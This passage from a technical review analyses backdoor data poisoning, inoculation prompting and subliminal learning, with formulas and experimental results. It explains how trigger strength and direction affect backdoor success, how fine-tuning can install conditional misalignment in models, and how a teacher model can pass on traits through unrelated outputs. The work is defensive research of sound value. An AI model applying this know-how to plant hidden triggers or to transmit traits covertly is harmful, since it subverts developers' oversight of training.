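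They analysed linear classifiers trained with a convex loss and a penalty on squared weights. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker takes negative examples that make up a fraction f of the training set, adds αv to each input and labels it positive. The vector v has length 1 and gives the trigger's direction, while α sets its strength. They assumed that this direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, so noise from limited data doesn't disappear as the training set grows.

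For squared loss, the average weight on the trigger is approximately

aα / (b + dα²), where

a = τfq(1 + 2τ(1 − f)m), b = 1 + τm, d = τfq(1 + τ(1 − f)m).

The number q is vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v, which measures how flat the loss is along the trigger, and m is the same expression with μ in place of v. The factor τ depends on Σ, the penalty and the number of parameters per example, but not on the trigger. The trigger weight has α in the numerator and α² in the denominator, so as α grows, the weight rises to a maximum at α = √(b/d) and then falls towards zero.

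The simplest case has no difference between the classes, unit variance in every direction, no penalty and unlimited data. The trigger weight is then fα/(1 + fα²), the same as the corrected formula for random data. The table shows the result for 5% poison.

| Strength of the training trigger | First-order prediction | Exact trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.112 |
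| 10 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.048 |

A training trigger of strength 20 is no better than one of strength 1, because the model only has to output about 1 on the poisoned examples. If the trigger is very strong, a tiny weight is enough, and that weight has little effect on the weaker trigger in a test image.

A first-order argument does not predict the peak. At the clean model, each poisoned example has a gradient along the trigger proportional to α, so its predicted influence keeps growing as the trigger gets stronger. But the poisoned examples also add a curvature of fα² in that direction, which the first-order formula leaves out because it uses the Hessian of the clean model. The formula is accurate when fα² is much less than 1, which for 5% poison means a trigger strength well below 4.5.

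Flynn and colleagues prove that the peak also exists for a broad class of other convex losses, including the logistic loss, for which the trigger weight eventually falls at least as fast as log(α)/α. Under the logistic loss, an example that the model already classifies with confidence contributes little to the gradient, and a strong trigger makes the poisoned examples very easy to classify.

This is consistent with the finding by Cinà and colleagues that models learn larger triggers faster. They enlarged the trigger in the training and test images together. In the simplest case, the effect at test time is then α times the trigger weight, or fα²/(1 + fα²), which always rises with α.

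An influence argument does correctly predict the best direction for the trigger. For squared loss, the trigger weight rises with q at every strength, so the attack works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least. This is the flattest direction of the loss, where the inverse Hessian is largest.

A stronger trigger also makes the model more accurate on clean data. The poisoned examples come from the negative class but have positive labels, so with a weak trigger they act like ordinary labelling errors and reduce the weight on the real difference between the classes. With a strong trigger, the model can fit their labels using the trigger alone. The weight on the real difference is then larger relative to the noise from a limited dataset, which improves accuracy. In a calculation based on CIFAR-10 images, this noise made up about a fifth of the variance in the classifier's output.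 With unlimited data the noise would vanish, and the size of the weight would barely affect accuracy.

The researchers tested these predictions on about 9,600 training images of airplanes and cars. They poisoned 5% of the images with a 2 × 2 pixel patch, varying the patch's strength during training and keeping the strength fixed at test time. Over 25 runs of logistic regression, clean accuracy rose with training trigger strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. Artificial data with the same mean and covariance as the images gave very similar curves. A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern, although the theory doesn't cover deep networks.

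### Longer training

Longer training usually strengthens a backdoor if the poison stays in the data. When Cinà and colleagues trained with 5% poison for 50 epochs instead of 10, attack success rose from 41.6% to 52.6% for their ResNet-18 and from 72.0% to 80.7% for the larger ResNet-50. Granziol found that longer training can also undo much of the benefit of a penalty.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
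|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Training for 450 epochs with the strongest penalty gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as training for 90 epochs with the middle penalty. The paper concludes that augmentation and the penalty together can make networks "immune to data poisoning", but the last row suggests the network may not have had time to learn the backdoor.

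Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer a theory of how the effect of poison grows during training. They measure this effect as the relative increase in a language model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on clean text, and don't study backdoors. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the share of poison, ε, and found that the increase was roughly proportional to εᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a that changed with training time and model size.

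This is surprising, because for smooth losses the exponent should be 2. Suppose that the clean model is at an exact minimum with a positive definite Hessian H, and that this is also a minimum of the loss on the evaluation data. Poison then moves the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g, where g is the difference between the gradients of the poison loss and the clean loss. This is the usual influence formula. But the gradient of the evaluation loss is zero at its minimum, so the first-order effect on that loss is also zero, and what remains is

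(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g,

where G is the curvature of the evaluation loss. Doubling the poison should therefore quadruple the damage, and a first-order argument would predict no damage at all.

To explain the other exponents, Halder and colleagues drop the assumption that training has finished. They start from a late checkpoint, treat the loss as quadratic from there on, and write the difference between the poisoned and clean runs after further training time T as

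poisoned parameters − clean parameters ≈ εψ(T).

The displacement ψ(T) is a first-order effect, like influence, but it depends on the length of training. In a direction with curvature h, a constant push moves the parameters in proportion to (1 − e^(−hT))/h, the continuous version of the earlier formula for unrolled training. For a curvature of 0.01, this factor is 9.5 at T = 10 and 63 at T = 100. Longer training therefore lets the poison move the parameters far along flatter and flatter directions.

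The same displacement should change a backdoor measure A by about ε∇Aᵀψ(T). Unlike the clean loss, A normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean model, so the change is proportional to ε for small amounts of poison. If the trigger lies in a flat direction, the backdoor should keep getting stronger after the model has learned its main task, which fits the results for the ResNets.

Halder and colleagues assume that a network has so many flat directions that the values of 1/h follow a power law. The size of the displacement that builds up after the checkpoint, I(T), then grows as T^γ, while the clean run's remaining distance from its final point, B(T), shrinks as T^(−β), with β larger than γ. Expanding the evaluation loss to second order gives four contributions to the damage:

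εΓT^(−δ) + εΓT^γ + εB(T)I(T) + ½ε²I(T)².

Γ measures the mismatch between the training and evaluation data. The first contribution comes from poison the model had already absorbed at the checkpoint, which fades at a rate set by δ. The second comes from the mismatch Γ measures, and the third arises because the clean run has not finished. A first-order argument accounts for these three but omits the fourth, which grows with the square of the amount of poison.

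If the mismatch dominates, the damage grows as εT^γ at first and as ε²T^(2γ) once T is well beyond ε^(−1/γ). If the unfinished clean run matters more, its contribution falls with time while the squared one rises, and they balance when T is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that point, the damage is proportional to

ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

For example, the exponent is 1.33 when β = 1 and γ = 0.5. The researchers associate the first regime with smaller language models and the second with larger ones. As evidence for the power law, they analysed the curvature of a 168-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens. The share of directions with 1/h above a given value fell roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of that value.

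Applying these exponents to the experiments is a problem because the experiments compare different amounts of poison after the same length of training, while the exponent of 1.33 only holds if T changes with ε so that the two contributions stay balanced. Suppose that T is fixed at 100 and both contributions have a constant of 1 apart from the ½. Raising the poison from 0.01% to 0.1% then multiplies the damage by 14, and raising it from 0.1% to 1% multiplies it by 40. The exponent rises from 1 towards 2 as the poison increases, so a single power law fitted over a limited range could easily have an exponent of about 1.33. But a sum of positive terms in ε and ε² can't give an exponent below 1 at a fixed T, so this sum doesn't explain the exponents between 0 and 1 that the paper attributes to smaller models.

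Exponents below 1 do arise in a regression that the researchers solved exactly. Its inputs are heavy-tailed (a few are extremely large), and the developer clips values above a threshold. A higher threshold preserves more of the clean signal but lets the poison do more damage. Suppose an input variable exceeds t with probability t^(−s). With the best threshold, the damage is proportional to ε^(s/(s+2)) if the number of examples per parameter stays fixed as ε shrinks, and to ε^(2−2/s) if there are unlimited examples per parameter.

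The exponents differ because one poisoned example can ruin a parameter's estimate when there are few examples per parameter, while many examples average the poison out. Simulations matched both formulas. When s is 2, the exponent is 0.5 if data are scarce and 1 if they are plentiful, so removing 99% of the poison reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

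## Training prompts and teacher outputs that pass on or suppress a trait

A developer can also change what a model learns by adding an instruction to the training prompts or by training on another model's responses. Researchers have explained the effects of both by comparing gradients, without an inverse Hessian. Leaving out the inverse Hessian can reverse the sign of an influence, so it isn't obvious that these explanations should work.

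### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting trains a model on prompts that include an instruction to show an unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed it at the same time in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on programming solutions that cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only that test, the model cheated less afterwards than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training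 and testing.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals.

They argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it in general. To test this, they first taught a small model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob too. The prompt therefore kept German from spreading to Bob only because the model already associated the prompt with German. A similar experiment with capital letters had a weaker effect.

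### A formula for inoculation

Wichers and colleagues give a simple model in an appendix. Let T* be the level of the trait that the training data reward, and let Tₛ be the level that the original model shows when it receives the instruction. Training then changes the trait under ordinary prompts by

k(T* − Tₛ),

where k is the share of the effect that carries over from the training prompts to ordinary ones. The model assumes that training always brings the trait to T* under the training prompt, and that k is roughly constant.

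Suppose the trait starts at 10 on a scale of 100, the data reward a level of 80, and k is 1. Training with ordinary prompts raises the trait to 80. If an instruction in the training prompts already elicits a level of 60, training adds only 20, and the trait ends at 30 under ordinary prompts. If the instruction elicits 90, training lowers the trait to zero.

The researchers tested the model by training GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits. When the training prompts asked for brevity, training on playful, brief responses passed on almost all the playfulness but not the brevity. When the prompts asked for playfulness, training on empathetic, playful responses passed on neither trait, probably because playful responses also tend to be empathetic. Across 32 combinations of trait, training data and instruction, the estimated k was close to 1, and a little lower where the effects were large.

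The formula predicts that instructions that elicit more of the trait before training will suppress it better afterwards. In four of five settings, the correlation between elicitation and suppression was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen model trained to cheat, none of the instructions elicited cheating before training, yet they still reduced it afterwards. An instruction could make a cheating solution more probable but still too rare to appear in a sample of answers, though the researchers didn't test this.

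### The same account in terms of influence

Neither paper uses influence functions, but one can derive a similar result from gradients. Let p be the probability that the model gives the response with the trait under the training prompt, and let s = log(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. The gradient of the loss, −log p, is −(1 − p)∇s. If A measures the trait under ordinary prompts, one training step with learning rate η changes A by about

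η(1 − p) ∇Aᵀ∇s.

The factor 1 − p is the strength of the example's pull. It is 0.95 if the response has a probability of 5%, and 0.30 if the instruction raises that probability to 70%. The dot product measures how well the pull under the training prompt aligns with behaviour under ordinary prompts. An instruction can therefore protect the model by weakening the pull or reducing the alignment. For a long response, the formula applies to the choices that reveal the trait, such as whether the first word is Spanish.

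This prediction covers one step and overstates the benefit over a full training run. If training continues until p reaches 99%, the log-odds rise by 7.5 when p starts at 5% and by 3.7 when it starts at 70%. The instruction cuts the first step's pull by two thirds but the total change by only half.

If the trait has a probability of 5% under ordinary prompts and its log-odds there rise by the full 3.7, its probability rises to 69%. If only half of that rise carries over, the probability rises to 26%. This calculation uses Wichers and colleagues' formula, but with the trait measured in log-odds and k equal to ∇Aᵀ∇s/‖∇s‖². The trait stays near its original level only if the instruction elicits it almost as strongly as the data do, or if very little of the training carries over.

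### Inoculating against a backdoor

Tan and colleagues also tried to block a backdoor. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the request and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions, but only when the trigger was present.

They then added the same system prompt to every training example. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did little to weaken the backdoor. A prompt that said the assistant was malicious only when a request contained the trigger weakened it greatly, and so did one that described the trigger only as "an unusual token". A developer who suspects a backdoor can therefore use this defence without knowing the trigger or which examples are poisoned.

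The gradient account suggests why the plain prompt failed. Telling the model to be evil makes insecure code more likely with or without the trigger, so training still has to create the difference between the two cases. A prompt that mentions an unusual token creates that difference before training.

### The trait survives behind other prompts

The formula implies that inoculation doesn't erase the trait. In the example where the instruction elicits a level of 60, the trait ends at 30 under ordinary prompts but at 80 under the inoculation prompt. Tan and colleagues found that prompts such as "You are evil" and "You write secure code" readily brought out misalignment in their inoculated models.

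In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions asked for answers in an unusual format. When the researchers asked the trained model its name and requested the same format, it said Hitler 31% of the time.

Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts suppressed the models' tendency to call themselves Hitler in nine of ten training runs, as long as the test had no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some also did so after "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

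A constant k can't explain this. If training had the same effect under every prompt, a harmless prompt that didn't elicit the trait before training would be no more dangerous afterwards than having no system prompt. The influence version allows for the difference, because ∇A depends on the test prompt, and prompts with similar wording probably have similar gradients. One could measure the alignment for each test prompt before training. But that wouldn't explain the variation between runs, since "be funny" produced Hitler up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. All the runs started from the same model, so comparing gradients there gives the same result for every run.

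Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem as with inoculation when they diluted bad data with harmless data or gave the bad behaviour an innocent reason. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% on a dull road trip | 8.7% on a dull fishing trip |
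| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 25.0% when asked to answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |

Further training on harmless chats helped more. After 10,000 chats, a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the Python cue, still about ten times the rate without the cue. But harmless data can also strengthen a trait tied to a prompt, as it did with the inoculated reward hacking in Clarke and colleagues' experiment.

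The gradient account predicts that inoculation should be safest when the model itself writes the training responses under the inoculation prompt, because those responses are then hardly surprising to it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with confident wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers showed no misalignment under harmless or opposite prompts. Under the exact inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on answers from a Qwen model. The rate was lower, as predicted, but still high for data the model wrote itself. In a similar test, using a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

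### Remedies

Inoculating every example leaves none that show the model how to behave without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore included some clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They gave these examples varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and put the inoculation prompt on all the others. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, but they repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training run.

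In all six combinations of model and traits, the unwanted trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the prompts mattered as well as the repetition. This fits the gradient account, since inoculation only weakens the push towards the trait, while a clean example with an ordinary prompt pushes against it.

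Clean examples have to be chosen carefully, because putting examples with the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts made the trait appear much more often. Putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. The researchers therefore replaced up to half of the bad responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, which reduced the trait under that prompt roughly in proportion.

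Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's layers. They first trained this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then froze it and left it attached while they trained a second adapter on the mixed data, and discarded the first afterward. With the first adapter attached, the loss on the mixed data was lower from the start, as it must be if the explanation is correct.

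Inoculation adapters also work for traits that no instruction can elicit. The researchers trained a model on French answers written in a cipher it didn't know. An inoculation prompt failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, but with inoculation adapters it learned French without reliably learning the cipher. The simplest version of the adapter also left far fewer prompts that brought the unwanted trait back than inoculation prompting did, perhaps because there was no wording for the trait to become associated with. But it kept less of the wanted trait, and the versions that kept more also left more of these triggers. The averages over nine set-ups have wide confidence intervals, so it's unclear how large the overall improvement is.

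### The theorem behind subliminal learning

Tan and colleagues also tried inoculation on subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Telling the copy during training that it loved owls prevented the increase. Telling it that it *hated* owls also worked, but telling it that it loved birds did not. A prompt to hate owls doesn't elicit a love of them, so the explanation based on surprise needs some adjustment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the copy learns to give more prominence to the word "owl".

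Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first described subliminal learning in 2025, proved a theorem about why unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small gradient descent step d on its own training loss. The student then takes a step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which may be unrelated to the teacher's task.

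Let J contain the derivatives of the network's outputs on those inputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's step changes the outputs by about Jd. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, one step of gradient descent moves the student by

ηJᵀJd.

The dot product of this move with the teacher's is

η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. To first order, the student's step therefore can't raise the teacher's loss, and it lowers that loss unless Jd is zero, meaning that the inputs don't reveal the teacher's change at all. If the student starts from different parameters, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, the product is no longer a square, and the guarantee disappears.

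The theorem covers the teacher's loss but not every trait. Suppose the teacher moves two parameters by d = (3, −2) and J = (1, 2). The output changes by 3 − 4 = −1, so the student moves by −η(1, 2). The dot product with the teacher's move is η(−3 + 4) = η, which is positive, as the theorem predicts. But the first parameter, which rose in the teacher, falls in the student, so a trait that depends only on this parameter would move in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

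The missing inverse Hessian does no harm here. If J stays fixed, one can follow the student through K steps of imitation. Along an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue λ, the student covers a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴷ

of the teacher's move, which lies between 0 and 1 when ηλ is at most 1. The student may lag far behind the teacher in some directions, but it never moves the opposite way along an eigenvector. Curvature can't reverse the sign because the same matrix, JᵀJ, determines both the push and the curvature. In a real network, J changes during training, and this argument no longer guarantees anything. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) makes the same reservation about the theorem, and adds that a teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal at first but can leave the student with a smaller share of what it learned.

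### Many steps on handwritten digits

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses an image classifier with extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student saw no digits in training and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It still classified 75.2% of test digits correctly when it started from the same parameters as the teacher, and 9.5% when it did not. When the researchers froze the layers shared by the digit outputs and the extra outputs, accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as before the student was trained.

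They extend the theorem to many steps by splitting the student's change into three parts. The first can't oppose the teacher's learning, the second comes from the drift of the derivatives, and the third comes from interference between training images. They assume the last two are noise that averages out over a long run, so the extension explains how transfer could persist but doesn't prove that it will.

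In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment directly in a similar classifier with three extra outputs. At each of almost 300 steps, they compared the gradient of the student's imitation loss with the gradient of its loss on real digits. Across 100 runs, their dot product was positive on 78% of the steps. The average cosine was only 0.0075, so the gradients were almost perpendicular, but this small alignment added up to an average accuracy of 55.3%.

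To test whether the agreement caused the learning, they removed the part of each imitation step that pointed the same way as the digit gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing, while the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the first-order account in this network.

It also explains why liminal training, a defence that Atsushi Yanagisawa and colleagues proposed in 2025, failed in the digit classifier. The method penalises the student for moving away from its original outputs early in training, then gradually removes the penalty. It had worked in small language models. In the digit classifier, it reduced the alignment during the first pass through the data but lowered the final accuracy only to 49.0%, because the student resumed imitating the teacher once the penalty had faded and learned the digits late. Removing the aligned part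 of each step works, but it requires a gradient for the trait, which a developer can't compute without knowing what the teacher is passing on.

### Steering vectors in language models

Most experiments with language models fall outside the theorem, because the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, not from a change to its parameters. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a first-order argument that covers this case. It compares the log-probability that the biased teacher assigns to its own answers with the log-probability that other models assign to them. Averaged over those answers, the difference is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are never negative, so the average log-probability is at least as high under the biased teacher as under the other models. Inferring a change in the student from this result requires further approximations, which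 hold only for a small step.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more concrete mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researchers found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly consistent direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's number lists shifts in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists almost eliminated the transfer of the trait. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

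This helps to explain which traits transfer. The vector alone changed the model's stated favourite more for some animals than for others. Across 16 animals in a Qwen model, the strength of this effect had a correlation of 0.75 with how well the preference passed to a student. Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect never transferred. Vectors taken from one model also did little to predict another model's number lists, which fits the observation that teacher and student usually have to be the same model.

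As a first-order argument predicts, a training step on numbers from a teacher that prefers cats pushes the activations more towards the cat direction than a step on ordinary numbers does, but only slightly. When Blank and colleagues trained students with plain gradient descent, the preference didn't transfer, even though these students fitted the data about as well as others did. Transfer required an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. With plain gradient descent, a few adapter parameters with very large gradients dominated the training and masked the signal. Another group reports that plain gradient descent can work with careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

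The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to Adam. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, so in the example with d = (3, −2), it would move the student in the direction (−1, −1). The dot product with the teacher's move is then −3 + 2 = −1, which has the wrong sign. For language models, Adam produced visible transfer, while the optimiser that the theorem covers did not. The lack of visible transfer is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only the sign of the effect, not its size. Kitkana and Arora also used Adam, so the theorem didn't guarantee the positive alignment they found empirically.

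Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, question whether a steering vector explains the usual case. They made some teachers love an animal by adding a vector and others with a system prompt. Students of the steered teachers learned a shift that closely matched the vector, at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of the prompted teachers acquired the preference at least as well, but without that shift. Training a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' lists also failed.

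Hadley and Gultepe took their vectors from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt caused. A student could imitate that shift without matching a vector for the animal. But this doesn't explain why training a vector directly on the lists failed, so the role of steering vectors with prompted teachers remains unsettled.

Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student before making the lists. This strengthened the transfer 1.9-fold in a Gemma model and 1.3-fold in a Llama model. The result suggests that the transfer relies on accidental connections in the weights, which the student shares only because it started as a copy of the teacher. If the lists had carried the preference through meaningful associations, such as a cat's nine lives, noise should have weakened the transfer.
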